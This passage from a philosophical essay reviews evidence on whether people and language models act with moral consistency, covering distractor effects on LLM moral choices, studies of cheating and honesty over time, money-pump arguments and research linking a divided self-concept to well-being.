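The opposite test is to change something irrelevant and check whether the choice stays the same. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) collected 30 short texts and 30 images that were pleasant, neutral or unpleasant, such as a description of a foul smell. They showed these to models before asking unrelated moral questions. They tested Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 4B and GPT-4.1 with the texts, and similar small models from the Gemma, Llama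 and Qwen families with the images.

One set of questions had a clear right action, such as helping the victim of a hit-and-run. Llama 3.2 was on average about 30 percentage points less likely to choose it after an unpleasant text than after no text. Most of this drop was not due to the unpleasantness, because no model was more than about 9 points less likely to choose the right action after an unpleasant text than after a neutral one. The text's mood mattered much more when Gemma 3 judged other people's everyday behaviour. The model was about 48 points more likely to call an action wrong after an unpleasant text than after no text, and about 53 points more likely than after a neutral one.

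The effects were smaller on GPT-4.1, and the other models tested were small, so the results may not apply to more capable systems. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context didn't reliably help.

Shaw and colleagues accept that people can disagree about what is morally irrelevant. When they let Qwen3 4B reason before answering, it sometimes connected the distractor to the question. In one case it suggested that an earlier experience with an untidy roommate might have put the person in a bad mood, and considered this when deciding what the person would do. A bad mood can help predict whether someone will stop for an injured stranger, but it doesn't justify leaving him there, so under Broome's rule it wouldn't make the two occasions different.

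## How consistent people are when measured repeatedly

Unlike Milgram, Hartshorne and May tested the same people in several situations. *Studies in Deceit* (1928) reports their results on schoolchildren's honesty.

Hartshorne and May gave children chances to copy, peep, fake results, lie and steal. The tests covered intelligence, speed and coordination, among other things, and took place at school, at home and at parties (Garcia-Rada, Mann and colleagues, 2018, *The Adaptive Liar*). Individual children were fairly consistent when they repeated a test in the same situation, but their conduct in one kind of test did not predict their conduct in another well. Hartshorne and May concluded that there was no general trait of honesty.

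Psychologists express this kind of consistency as a correlation, which is 1 if children's scores in one test match their scores in another perfectly and 0 if the two are unrelated. The figure usually quoted for Hartshorne and May's tests is about 0.23. Suppose half the children cheat in each of two tests. A correlation of 0.23 would then mean that about 62% of the children who cheated in one test also cheated in the other, compared with about 38% of those who hadn't. The first test would help predict who cheated in the second, but the prediction would be wrong for more than a third of the children.

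A correlation compares people with one another, so it doesn't measure how much they all change together. If every child cheated twice as often at home as at school, the correlation between the two settings could still be perfect.

Walter Mischel reviewed the evidence on personality in his 1968 book. He later wrote that his conclusions were upsetting because he proposed that researchers "had been looking in the wrong places". They had assumed that someone who was more conscientious than others in one situation would also be more conscientious than them in other situations where conscientiousness mattered, but the results repeatedly fell short of this expectation. Mischel's solution was to look for stable if-then patterns linking situations to behaviour.

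Others saw more consistency in the children's results. In 1963 the psychologist Roger Burton reanalysed them by finding the single combined score that captured the most variance, the usual measure of how much scores differ. Garcia-Rada and colleagues report that this score accounted for more than a third of the variance, and that Burton took this as support for a general trait. But six tests that all correlated with one another at 0.23 would produce a combined score accounting for about 36% of the variance, so a figure like Burton's is compatible with weak correlations.

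### Averaging twenty tests

The psychologist Seymour Epstein answered the sceptics in a 1979 paper on "predicting most of the people much of the time". He argued that a single act is a poor measure of a person. A child may copy an answer one day because she slept badly or could see her neighbour's paper. Over many occasions such chance influences tend to cancel out, and the average mostly reflects what the occasions have in common.

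The effect is surprisingly large. If any two tests correlate at *r*, the averages of two separate sets of *n* tests correlate at

*nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

With *r* at 0.23 and *n* at 20, this is 4.6 divided by 5.37, or about 0.86. So even if single tests are only weakly related, the average of 20 tests can measure differences in children's overall honesty very reliably.

This is a good reply to anyone who inferred from the weak correlations that children don't differ in honesty, but it doesn't make a child's next act easy to predict. On the same assumptions, her average over 20 tests would correlate with her result in a twenty-first at only about 0.44. Even an average over an unlimited number of tests would reach only about 0.48, the square root of 0.23, and would account for 23% of the variance in the next result. An accountant's average honesty is therefore a much better guide for a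 firm that wants her to keep its books for ten years than for a client who needs her to refuse one particular bribe.

The calculation also assumes that any two tests correlate equally well, but Hartshorne and May's tests correlated better when they involved similar motives or settings. Suppose that classroom tests correlate with one another at 0.4, as do party tests, but that a classroom test and a party test correlate at only 0.05. The average of 20 classroom tests would then correlate with the average of 20 party tests at only about 0.12. Averaging reduces chance variation, but it can't make behaviour in two kinds of situation more closely related. A high correlation between averages is good evidence for a global trait only if the two averages come from different kinds of situation. Epstein himself warned that averaging the wrong things together loses information.

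### One person at different moments

William Fleeson, an American psychologist, studied how much a person's behaviour varies in daily life. In such studies, people report several times a day how they have just been behaving, such as how talkative or organised they were. Fleeson treats a trait as the whole spread of a person's reports rather than as a single score. In 2001 he found that this spread is typically wide. Someone may be outgoing at lunch and withdrawn by four o'clock, yet her average over a week or so stays much the same and differs reliably from other people's.

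Later research supports him. *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* cites findings that differences between people account for only 18% to 33% of the variance in such reports, and that the rest is variation within the same person from one moment to the next. These figures are for the "Big Five" traits, which include extraversion and conscientiousness.

Epstein's arithmetic explains how people can vary so much and still have stable averages. If 18% to 33% of the variance lies between people, two random reports from the same person will correlate at 0.18 to 0.33, while averages of 20 reports will correlate at about 0.81 to 0.91. Questionnaires also predict averages better than single moments. Fleeson and a colleague found in 2009 that scores on an extraversion questionnaire correlated at 0.38 with people's average reported behaviour, but at only 0.18 with a single report.

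Extraversion is not a moral trait, so findings about it may not apply to traits that are. Wagner and Gander (2024), in *Character strength traits, states, and emotional well‐being*, asked 199 German-speaking people to record every day for two weeks how much they had shown 24 character strengths, including honesty, fairness and kindness. Most of the strengths varied a great deal from day to day, but people's averages matched their answers to a general questionnaire well.

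Some of this variation has little to do with character. A person can be kind on almost any day, but can forgive only when someone has wronged them. Strengths differ in how much they depend on the situation, and Wagner and Gander found that this difference helped to predict how much each one varied.

### Truthfulness at someone else's choosing

How consistent people appear depends greatly on which situations researchers choose. In one of six recent studies of truthful communication (2,797 people in total), 199 people recalled up to ten situations in which they had a particular aim, such as avoiding blame, impressing someone or giving bad news. For each situation, they rated how truthful they had been, how much they had wanted to be truthful, and how right it had seemed. They were less truthful when they wanted to avoid blame or get out of a conversation, and more truthful when they had bad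 news to give. About 90% of the variance was between situations rather than between people.

In another of the studies, 181 people reported twice a day for three weeks on conversations they had just had, and only 48% of the variance lay within individuals. The researchers had chosen the aims in the earlier study expecting some to encourage truthfulness and others to discourage it, and an ordinary week probably contains fewer such contrasts. So neither percentage measures how consistent people are in general. People will seem more changeable when researchers ask about sharply different pressures than when researchers follow them through their usual routines.

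Daily records of lying give a similar result to the three-week study. About 58% of the variance came from stable differences between people and 42% from day-to-day changes. Roughly three-quarters of the people consistently told few lies, while a few prolific liars told most of the lies.

All these figures depend on people reporting their own lies honestly. Someone who hid every lie from the researchers would appear consistently honest.

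### Nineteen thousand recordings

Bollich, John Doris and colleagues (2015), in *Eavesdropping on Character*, avoided this problem by recording what people said. Over one or two weekends, 186 adults wore a device that recorded for less than a minute every 9 to 18 minutes. Research assistants checked about 19,000 recordings for 14 kinds of behaviour, such as thanking, apologising, offering help, bragging and blaming.

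Two groups, of 73 and 11 people, wore the device on two weekends. In the larger group, the weekends were about ten weeks apart, and moral behaviour on the first correlated with moral behaviour on the second at an average of 0.52. In the smaller group, they were four weeks apart and the average was 0.47. Bollich and colleagues compared this with how often people used neutral words such as "the" and "of", which they expected to be very stable. The averages for these words were 0.45 in the larger group and 0.26 in the smaller one, so moral behaviour was at least as stable as the use of these words.

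Some behaviours were much more consistent than others. In the larger group, apologising correlated at 0.84 between the two weekends, but expressing gratitude correlated at only 0.05. Someone who said thank you unusually often on one weekend was hardly more likely than anyone else to do so on the other.

Some of the stability may also have come from the listeners. The same assistants coded both weekends for each person, so an assistant who was quick to hear an offer of help could have raised that person's score both times. In the larger group, the assistants agreed poorly about help (0.27, where 1 is perfect agreement), yet helping had a stability of 0.83. This can't explain all of the stability, because the assistants agreed almost perfectly about apologies, which were just as stable.

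Bollich and colleagues acknowledge that they did not strictly test consistency across situations. A woman who spends every weekend with the same family may sound the same each time because her situation has not changed. Doris explains much of people's apparent consistency this way. Bollich and colleagues suggest recording people at home, at work and with friends to separate the effect of the person from that of the situation. Such recordings would still reveal little about cheating, because people usually cheat silently.

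### Three chances to cheat

The largest of the recent studies, *Cheat, cheat, repeat* (Thielmann, Hilbig and colleagues, 2025), measured dishonesty in 1,916 people three times, up to three years apart. In one game, each player wrote down a number from one to eight, saw a random number on a screen, and said whether the two matched (VICE, *Study Says People Who Cheat Once Are Probably Going To Cheat Again*). The other games were a coin toss and a lottery. Players gained by claiming a win, and nobody could check whether the claim was true. The researchers varied the size of the reward and whether it was money or escape from a tedious task.

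Nobody could identify individual liars, so the researchers estimated dishonesty from the totals. Suppose honest players would match the number on the screen one time in eight, and 40% of all players claim a match. About 31% must have been willing to lie, because 31% plus an eighth of the remaining 69% is about 40%.

Now suppose the same people play another game with the same odds, and 40% again claim to have won. If lying in one game had nothing to do with lying in the other, 16% would claim to have won both. If exactly the same people were willing to lie both times, 32.5% would. The closer the real figure is to 32.5%, the more consistent people are.

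Thielmann and colleagues used a more elaborate statistical model and found strong consistency in most cases. People's honesty and humility scores on a personality questionnaire were also related to their behaviour. A chart on the website of one of the team's labs gives results for 796 people across the three games, so the evidence on all three may come from fewer than half of the participants.

This is strong evidence that dishonesty is more than a reaction to passing circumstances. People's tendency to cheat lasted for years and across different games and rewards, which makes it much broader than the narrowest traits Doris describes, such as courage under one kind of gunfire. But the team deliberately chose games that all offered the same sort of temptation, a private gain from a lie that nobody could detect. In the Max Planck Society's *Once a Liar, always a Liar?* (2025), Thielmann explains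 that earlier researchers had compared very different situations, and that similar ones give a less distorted picture. She also urges caution in generalising from one situation to another.

The result is therefore closer to stability over time than to consistency across different kinds of situation. It doesn't show whether someone who lies about a coin toss will also lie to her husband. VICE went much too far in reporting that dishonesty is a part of someone's personality "that never goes away", since three years of similar games can't show that.

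Leisge, Kaczmarek and Schaefer (2024), in *How often do you cheat?*, used tasks that had less in common. They asked 63 students, most of them in sports science, to look for differences between pairs of pictures, half of which were identical, and to take a throwing test and a strength test. The students reported their own scores and earned money for good ones. The researchers knew the true scores, so they could tell who had reported too high a score, although some of these students may have made honest mistakes.

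Of the 63 students, eight never cheated, 28 cheated in one task, 17 in two and ten in all three. Leisge and colleagues concluded that a person's level of dishonesty was relatively stable across the tasks, but these numbers give that conclusion little support. The students cheated in about 49% of the tasks overall. If each had cheated at random at that rate, we would expect about nine never to cheat, 24 to cheat once, 23 twice and seven every time. In a sample this small, the differences from the actual counts could easily be due to chance. How much people exaggerate may be more stable than whether they exaggerate at all.

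### Dishonest where?

Garcia-Rada and colleagues tested whether dishonesty differs by area of life. They asked 1,079 people in China, Colombia, Germany, Portugal and the United States how likely they were to commit each of 56 dishonest acts in eight areas: work, government, business, relationships, friends, religion, strangers and academic life. The acts included listing false qualifications on a résumé and lying when a partner asks whether one is attracted to someone else.

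The answers clustered by area of life. Someone who would lie at work was more likely to commit other dishonest acts at work than to deceive her friends. The differences between countries also depended on the area. We would expect this if many people resemble the accountant.

This study's weakness is that it measured what people said they would do. Participants imagined themselves in any situation that didn't apply to them, so a student might have had to guess how he would behave in an office. People may also find some kinds of dishonesty easier to admit than others. Someone might confess to cheating on her taxes but not to deceiving her friends, even if she did both equally often.

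Other evidence on differences between settings is mixed. Wagner and Gander mention two studies of everyday honesty, fairness, compassion and moral courage that reported high consistency across time and situations, and another that found people's virtues varied with their social role. Both findings can be true, because a woman could be more patient as a mother than as a manager and still be more patient than other mothers and other managers.

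### What makes two situations alike

The studies' findings agree more than their conclusions do. Thielmann and colleagues found strong consistency when each situation offered the same kind of temptation. Hartshorne and May found much less when they compared copying in class with stealing at a party, but their tests also correlated better when the motives or settings were similar. People seem to be more consistent across situations that are more similar in structure.

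Thielmann and colleagues decided in advance what their games should have in common, and Garcia-Rada and colleagues sorted the acts they studied into areas of life before looking at the answers, so the finding isn't true by definition.

But the two teams had different ideas of what makes situations alike. Suppose the accountant had the chance both to pad a client's bill and to cheat her friends at cards, with no risk of being caught at either. A researcher who grouped situations by temptation would expect her to do both or neither, because the temptations are similar, while one who grouped them by area of life would expect her to cheat only her friends. To find out which grouping predicts behaviour better, a study would have to offer the same people several kinds of temptation in each of several areas of life, and none of these studies did.

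Most of these results are compatible with Doris's local traits. They are harder to reconcile with the view that people have no lasting moral differences. But they don't show that many people have virtues in the traditional sense, because a person can be more honest than most on average and still lie whenever she is afraid of being blamed.

### Honesty against what?

None of these studies tests whether a person's values form one coherent set. They mostly measured behaviour, or what people said about it. The truthfulness studies also asked about beliefs and motives, but only for a single value. A player who was honest in all three of Thielmann's games may have valued honesty above money each time, or she may have had a different reason in each game: superstition about coins, too much pride to cheat at numbers, and no interest in the lottery prize. Someone who cheated every time might also have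 coherent values, with money ranked above honesty.

The philosopher William Alston made a related point about the dispute over traits. He argued that data on how consistently people act across situations have little bearing on whether psychologists should describe people and explain their actions in terms of habits or in terms of aims and beliefs.

Researchers also have to decide which choices count as moral questions, and the people they study may disagree. *Why Are General Moral Values Poor Predictors of Concrete Moral Behavior* gives the example of choosing how to travel, which some people treat as a moral question because travel affects the environment and others don't. A man who cares about the environment but has never thought about how his car affects it may be thoughtless rather than inconsistent. Researchers could let people decide which of their choices raised moral questions, but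 then people could excuse their worst behaviour by not counting it.

To test coherence, researchers would have to give a person choices in different settings where several of her values conflict, and check whether all her choices could come from one ranking of those values. In Thielmann's games, people only chose between honesty and a small reward, never between honesty and loyalty to a friend or brother.

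## Whether inconsistency makes an agent irrational or unhappy

Defenders of unity say that inconsistent people harm themselves. Some argue that inconsistent preferences are irrational because they can lead a person to pay money and get nothing in return. Zeno claimed that people who live in conflict are unhappy. Simple arithmetic is enough to examine the first argument, but Zeno's claim needs evidence about real people.

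### Paying two pounds a day for nothing

Suppose a woman has a ticket for a football match on Saturday, and there is a concert at the same time. She prefers the concert when she is at work, where her colleagues talk about music, and the match when she is at home, where her family talks about football. In each place she would pay a pound to swap the other ticket for the one she prefers there.

Suppose a woman prefers a concert ticket to a match ticket when she is at work, but prefers the match ticket when she is at home. On Monday morning she has a match ticket, and a dealer phones her at work and offers to swap it for a concert ticket if she pays him a pound. She accepts. That evening he phones her at home and offers to swap the tickets back for another pound, and she accepts again. She now has her original ticket and two pounds less. If he does this every day, she will have lost ten pounds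 by Friday night. Philosophers call this a money pump, and many of them think that preferences which expose a person to it are irrational.

The argument assumes that the options are the same in both places. They are the same here because she will only go out once, on Saturday, and she gains nothing by holding a concert ticket for a few hours on Monday. But some people pay to end up where they started and don't mind the expense. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives the example of someone who pays to fly to Paris and then to fly home. She ends up back home with less money, but she wanted to see Paris and come back. Under Broome's rule for separating options, a week that includes Paris is a different option from a week at home.

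The argument also assumes that the woman responds to each telephone call without looking ahead, and that someone offers her the trades. Few people meet a dealer who knows their preferences this well. But a person can waste effort in the same way without a dealer. Suppose an accountant takes on her brother as a client and finds money missing. At the office she spends an hour recording the loss in his file. He telephones her at home, and she spends another hour deleting the entry. If she does this every day, she loses two hours a day and the file ends each day as it began.

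### How to keep the money

The woman with the ticket can protect herself by looking ahead. On Monday morning she knows that if she buys the concert ticket, she will pay to swap it back in the evening and end up with the match ticket and two pounds less. Both at work and at home, she would rather have the match ticket and all her money, so she refuses, even though her preferences about Saturday are as inconsistent as before.

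This works only if she can predict the offers and her own reactions to them. If she wrongly believes that the dealer won't call again, she will still lose the two pounds. Foresight might also lead her, while at work, to pay the dealer not to call her at home, so that she would be sure of going to the concert. She would then be treating her own evening preference as an obstacle, as Parfit's Russian nobleman treated his future conservatism.

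Another way to keep the money is to make a plan and stick to it. She might decide on Monday morning to make one exchange at most. She would then buy the concert ticket for a pound and keep it when the dealer called in the evening. At work she thinks the change of outing is worth a pound, but at home she doesn't. So at home she would have to act against what she prefers at the time, like Bratman's party guest who has resolved to drink only one glass of wine. She has a reason to do so, because she dislikes wasting money both at work and at home. But a plan to keep the match ticket would save even more money, and she can't use the threat of the money pump to decide which outing to choose.

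She could also stop ranking the two outings, which is different from thinking they are equally good. If she thought they were equally good, a free drink with the concert ticket would be enough to make her choose the concert. If she finds them hard to compare, the drink may leave her just as undecided. She then has no reason to pay for either exchange.

Leaving options unranked also carries a risk. Suppose her match ticket comes with a free meal. She might exchange it for a concert ticket, since she thinks neither is better, and later exchange that for a match ticket without the meal. She would then have lost the meal. To avoid this, she has to remember what she gave up and refuse anything clearly worse than something she could have kept. She can follow this rule without deciding whether she prefers music to football.

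A person can therefore avoid sure losses without having one fixed set of goals, as long as she doesn't pay for a series of trades that leaves her where she started. The philosopher who becomes a journalist may sell her philosophy books cheaply, but she loses money this way only if she buys them back. A dealer also couldn't easily exploit an accountant who keeps exact books for her clients and cheats her friends at cards, because she is choosing between different things in each situation. He could exploit her only if she wanted opposite things done with the same object, such as her brother's file. And an agent can be completely safe from money pumps and still have dreadful goals, like Atreus, who never pays anyone to undo his revenge.

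### Do losses make agents more coherent?

Defenders of coherence can reply that people who keep losing money have a reason to change, even if a philosopher can find loopholes for them. Katja Grace, who writes about the future of artificial intelligence, makes a version of this reply to Rohin Shah. Shah had pointed out that any behaviour is consistent with some set of preferences. For example, a creature that lies on the ground twitching might want to make exactly those twitches. If so, we can't predict what an agent will do just from knowing that it is coherent.

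Grace answers that an agent's coherence depends on the preferences it really has, not on whether an observer can invent preferences that fit its behaviour. She imagines a software assistant that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and finally saves $1 by agreeing to a deal that only covers evenings. It is now paying $6 a week and the owner can't go to the morning classes. If the assistant likes agreeing to things, it has done well. But if it wants its owner to have both a good membership and money, and weighs these aims differently in each decision, it is wasting money and has a reason to change.

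According to Grace, pressure can also come from whoever designs the agent, and from competitors who waste less. She expects the changes to be modest. A creature that is indifferent to trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one will probably settle on about twelve, rather than come to value some odd sequence of trades. She adds that an agent who works sometimes for a goal and sometimes against it achieves less than one who picks a side, just as two people who take turns driving toward different places won't get far in either direction.

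This is a good argument that waste creates pressure towards coherence, but the pressure may be weak. Grace notes that humans are still incoherent after hundreds of thousands of years, and that hypocrisy may even have benefited them as social animals. She also accepts that a creature which values a red ball at fifteen blue balls on Tuesdays and ten on other days is not incoherent and has no obvious reason to change. So the pressure applies only where a person's aims defeat one another. Even there, a small change may relieve it. The woman with the match ticket, for example, could stop answering the dealer's calls.

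### Are divided people unhappy?

If Rist is right that Zeno was appealing to observation, the most relevant observations come from psychologists who ask people to describe themselves separately in each of their roles. Donahue, Robins and colleagues (1993) did this with college students and middle-aged women in *The Divided Self*. In both groups, people who described themselves very differently in different roles had poorer emotional adjustment, including more depression, and tended to reject social norms.

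In *Trait Self and True Self* (1997), Sheldon, Ryan and colleagues used a similar method with 193 American students. Each student rated how well 40 adjectives, such as "talkative", "kind" and "careless", described them as a student, an employee, a son or daughter, a friend and a romantic partner. The researchers calculated how closely the ratings for each pair of roles matched, averaged the ten results and subtracted the average from one. A student who gave the same description in every role would score 0, and one whose descriptions were unrelated would score 1.

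Higher scores correlated moderately with more anxiety (0.34), more depression (0.37), more stress (0.38) and lower self-esteem (−0.42). The scores accounted for about 14% of the variance in how depressed students were, so many students could have been divided without being depressed.

Later research has mostly found the same thing. *The divided self and psychological (mal) adjustment* (2013) combined results from 54 samples spanning more than 50 years of research and found that, overall, more divided people were less well adjusted. But the link varies in size and can be very weak. Pilarska (2017), in *Effects of self-concept differentiation on sense of identity*, reports that correlations in earlier work ranged from 0.01 to 0.39. Among 544 Polish students, she found correlations of −0.01 to −0.19 between how divided they were and aspects of their sense of identity, such as feeling coherent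 or feeling like the same person over time.

Zeno therefore seems to have been partly right, since people who see themselves as different in different roles are, on average, somewhat less happy. But he was talking about people who live in conflict, and these questionnaires measure how much people see themselves as differing between roles. An accountant may be stern with her clients and playful with her friends without any conflict. The questionnaires also measure traits rather than values, and her values could be the same in both roles.

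### Pretending, and being likeable everywhere

Sheldon and colleagues suspected that having to pretend harms people more than varying between roles does. They asked the students how authentic they felt in each role, using statements such as "I have freely chosen this way of being" and "I am only this way because I have to be". Students were more satisfied in roles where they felt authentic. They were also more satisfied in roles where they resembled their general description of themselves, but this link disappeared once the researchers took authenticity into account. In the student role, those who more closely resembled their general description were slightly less satisfied.

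This suggests that someone can behave unusually in one role and be content there, as long as she feels she has chosen to. However, when Sheldon and colleagues compared students rather than single roles, the more divided students were still worse off than others who felt equally authentic, though the difference was smaller.

Consistent people may also be happier partly because they are consistently likeable. Locke, Church and colleagues (2017), in *Cross-Situational Self-Consistency in Nine Cultures*, asked 1,882 students which traits they showed in four social situations, and which traits they thought other people would approve of in each. People generally approve of much the same traits across situations. A student who is friendly and reliable with everyone will therefore be consistent, and will probably also have higher self-esteem because people like her.

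Locke and colleagues measured how well the traits students showed in one situation predicted the traits they showed in others. For American students, a difference of one point in one situation predicted a difference of 0.44 points in the others. Across all the countries, this figure was 0.083 higher for students whose self-esteem was one standard deviation above average. Once the researchers allowed for what students thought others would approve of, the increase was only 0.027. These beliefs about approval therefore seem to account for about two-thirds of the link between consistency and self-esteem.

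Locke and colleagues also cite two earlier studies in which people were happier if they consistently said they lacked undesirable traits, and less happy if they consistently said they had them. Someone who is rude to everyone is no better off for being consistent. The Stoics could accept this result, because they never thought consistency was enough by itself.

The evidence on culture is mixed. *The divided self and psychological (mal) adjustment* found that a divided self was more closely linked to poor adjustment in individualistic cultures. But *Relating Self-Concept Consistency to Hedonic and Eudaimonic Well-Being in Eight Cultures* (Locke and colleagues, 2014) found that consistent people had fewer negative feelings in all eight countries, including China and Japan, and the link did not differ significantly between countries. Zeno's claim probably isn't just a Western prejudice, though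 how well it holds may depend on what people expect of one another.

### Does division cause distress?

Part of the link between inconsistency and unhappiness may come from how psychologists measure inconsistency. Pilarska and Suchańska (2014), in *Self-Complexity and Self-Concept Differentiation*, describe an objection to studies that measure the spread of a person's ratings across roles. The spread depends partly on the average. Suppose a woman rates her loyalty in five roles on a scale from 1 to 7. If her average is 6.6, none of her ratings can be lower than 5, but if her average is 4, they can range from 1 to 7. People with high self-esteem tend to give themselves high ratings for good traits, so the arithmetic alone will make them look more consistent.

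Sheldon and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing patterns of ratings instead of measuring their spread, but such comparisons have other problems. For example, if a student gives herself nearly the same rating for every adjective within a role, there is hardly any pattern to compare. Pilarska and Suchańska found that division had weaker effects, or none, on people's sense of identity and style of thinking once they controlled for irrelevant influences on the scores. Anvari, Rensing and colleagues, in *Assessing Validity and Bias of Within-Person Variability in Affect and Personality*, likewise report that the link between variability and well-being depends on which measure researchers use.

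Even if the link is real, distress may come before a divided view of oneself. In the study of middle-aged women, Donahue and colleagues found that poor emotional adjustment at 21 predicted a more divided self-view more than 30 years later. People who were dissatisfied with how they performed their roles, or who often changed jobs and relationships, also had a more divided self-view nine years later. A woman who goes through two divorces and several jobs might well become both unhappier and less sure that she is the same person everywhere. Getting her to describe herself more uniformly would then do little to help.

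These findings don't rule out the opposite explanation. The women who were unhappy at 21 might have been unhappy because they were already divided. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to measure both division and distress repeatedly from an early age, or find a way to make people less divided and see whether they became happier.

Being divided may also matter less than being confused about oneself. Someone can be bold with her friends and timid with her father, and know this about herself. *The Divided Self Revisited* (2001) reports a study of 133 students that measured both how divided they were and how clearly they understood themselves. Adding clarity to the analysis increased the variance it explained in measures such as self-esteem, depression and anxiety by 9% to 33%.

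Pilarska found a related pattern when she sorted her students into three groups by how they thought about themselves. Among students who reflected on themselves a good deal but were less successful at fitting what they learned into a coherent whole, the more divided ones had a weaker overall sense of identity. Division made no clear difference to students who reflected little, or to those who reflected and were able to fit it together. This is closer to what Zeno said, since the students affected were the ones most likely to experience their differences as a conflict. It doesn't suggest that everyone who lives by different standards in different places is unhappy.

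Some psychologists have thought that having several distinct selves could even protect people. An accountant who sees herself only as an accountant has more to lose if her firm dismisses her than one who also sees herself as a sister and a card player. But Pilarska and Suchańska report that some studies of this idea found that people with more complex selves were better adjusted, some found that they were worse adjusted, and others found no difference.

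### When both sides are right

Ambivalent people feel their conflicts, and some philosophers think they are often right to feel them. Patricia Marino argues, against Frankfurt, that having inconsistent values is neither irrational nor self-undermining. Coates also defends ambivalence.

Comparing values with beliefs makes their position easier to understand. If a woman believes both that her father is alive and that he is dead, one of her beliefs must be false. But suppose he has died after a long and painful illness, and she feels both grief at losing him and relief that his pain is over. Both feelings respond to something true, so to become wholehearted, as Frankfurt recommended, she would have to ignore part of what happened.

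The same can be true when a person has to act. Suppose the accountant finds that her brother took the missing money himself, and she decides to record the loss. She can still care about his safety, and if she does, she is more likely to warn him first and help him find a lawyer. If she had talked herself out of caring, she would have recorded the same loss but done less to help him.

A person torn between two things they value may never decide, or may decide and then keep reopening the question. This danger comes from failing to settle what to do, not from valuing both things. The accountant can make a firm decision and still regret what they had to give up.

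This defence is convincing, but it supports ambivalence much better than it supports having different values in different places. If exact books and her brother's safety both matter, they matter at the office and at home. An accountant who saw her situation accurately would feel torn in both places. An accountant who cares only about the books at work and only about her brother at home avoids feeling torn by ignoring something that matters in each place. Unlike the first accountant, she might spend two hours a day changing his file back and forth. A person can therefore be ambivalent and still be consistent across situations.

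### Why people stick to their goals

Persisting with a goal has practical advantages even for someone still torn about it. Holton, Niv and O'Reilly's *The adaptive value of stubborn goals* reviews experiments in which people keep to their goals more stubbornly than seems sensible. In one, people chose between two goals and learned what each would require either before or after choosing. Those who learned this afterwards tended to stick with their first choice, although they hadn't yet invested anything in it.

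Holton and colleagues argue that this stubbornness can be useful outside the laboratory, and give the example of someone who decides in the morning to make lasagne for dinner. She can now ignore every other recipe, which saves her time and thought, and she is less likely to give in to an overpriced takeaway on her way home. A definite goal can also motivate someone when the reasons behind it are too remote to do so. For example, a footballer may play to stay healthy and see his friends, but during the match he simply tries to score.

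People can persist with a goal without ignoring bad news about it. In another experiment, people working towards a goal paid less and less attention to improvements in the alternatives, but they still noticed when their own goal lost value. This division of attention is usually sensible. It would have helped Millgram's professor in 1930s Germany only if he had noticed how much value his academic career had lost, but his policies required him to disregard the signs.

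Holton and colleagues accept that people sometimes keep pursuing a goal after it stops serving the values that led them to adopt it. Their argument is also about keeping a goal over time. It gives the woman with the match ticket a good reason to choose one outing and stop taking the dealer's calls. But it gives the accountant no reason to have the same goals at the card table as in the office, unless switching between them makes her lose track of both.

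### Being predictable to other people

Other people benefit when a person keeps to her goals. If a cook tells her housemate that she is making lasagne, he can buy the pasta on his way home. If she then makes a curry, she has wasted his trip, and he may not bother next time. Holton and colleagues point out that people who abandon shared plans risk a reputation that makes others less willing to work with them.

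Other people don't always need the accountant to be the same everywhere, though. Her clients need to know that she will keep exact books, and they can rely on that for years without knowing how she plays cards. A person with different standards in different settings can still be consistent in her dealings with each group of people, as long as the settings stay apart.

Her standards become harder to rely on when the settings overlap. If her brother became a client, neither he nor the firm's other clients could be sure whether she would treat him as a client or as a brother. Other people also have to guess where her standards change. A client who heard that she cheated at cards might reasonably wonder whether she would cheat over a small bill, and she would find it harder to reassure him than someone who was honest everywhere.

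But being predictable also has drawbacks. If her brother's creditors know that she will always put his safety first, they know that threatening him is a good way to get money out of her.

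## Whether full consistency is impossible

Inconsistency can lose people money, waste their effort and make others trust them less, so most people have some reason to reduce it. But some philosophers, and more recently some writers on AI safety, have argued that nobody could eliminate it completely. Their arguments are based on conflicts among values, the difficulty of combining values, the rules of rationality, the limits of memory and the way agents learn.

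An argument that no agent could integrate its values has to cover agents with better brains and luckier lives than ours. It therefore matters whether the impossibility is logical, physical or only practical.

### Values without a common measure

Isaiah Berlin, a twentieth-century historian of ideas, argued that people cannot fully realise everything they rightly value. A society that leaves the strong completely free will have little equality, for example, and a judge cannot give a criminal exactly what he deserves and also show him mercy. Berlin also denied that values share a common measure, such as pleasure, that people could use to decide how much liberty to give up for a certain amount of equality. He thought these conflicts come from the values themselves, so better people or governments would not end them.

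If Berlin is right, it is logically impossible to have everything worth having, but a person's values can still be coherent. A student who would love to be both a surgeon and a concert pianist may have to choose, and she can choose surgery and still miss the piano. Her values would be incoherent only if they directed her to do two incompatible things, and valuing both careers does not commit her to pursuing both.

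She may be unable to say that either career is better. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen argued in 1973 that such choices are inevitable, and that people can settle them only by an act of will. Altner (2021), in *A counterfactual account of diachronic structural rationality*, tries to explain why a decision like this should bind a person later, even though she could just as reasonably have chosen differently. On this account, she should reconsider in response to new information only if it would have affected her judgment when she first decided. Suppose Ann chooses computer science because she thinks it will be the easiest degree, and then does badly in her first exams. She should reconsider, because her results undermine her reason for choosing it. The surgeon shouldn't reconsider just because she hears a beautiful sonata, since she already knew how beautiful music could be. Altner's test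 seems sensible, and it lets a person keep to a decision without pretending that she has measured her options on one scale.

The English philosopher Bernard Williams argued in a 1965 paper that conflicts between obligations are more like conflicts between desires than conflicts between beliefs. A person who drops a false belief has nothing to regret, but a person who acts on the weightier of two conflicting obligations can still regret failing to meet the other, because it was not a mistake. His example was Agamemnon, the Greek commander who sacrificed his daughter so that his fleet could sail to Troy. Even if Agamemnon did the right thing, he had good reason to regret it.

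An agent can regret a choice and still be consistent, however. An accountant who records her brother's theft can be sorry that she did without changing her mind. Her regret may even be a sign that her values are stable, because she still cares about what she gave up.

Agamemnon is a harder case if he believes that, all things considered, he ought to kill his daughter and also that, all things considered, he ought to spare her. Heinzelmann points out in *Rationality is not coherence* that even these beliefs don't contradict each other. They would if he believed that he had no duty to kill her, but he only believes that he has a second duty too. He can't fulfil both duties, though, so his values are incoherent in the sense that matters here.

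Kant and Mill, among others, denied that real obligations can conflict like this. Even if they can, Agamemnon's values might never have conflicted if no goddess had held up his fleet. His case shows that bad luck can make an agent's values incoherent, which is a practical obstacle to full consistency. Full consistency would be logically impossible only if every possible set of values led to such a conflict in every possible life.

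### Three jobs and three reasons

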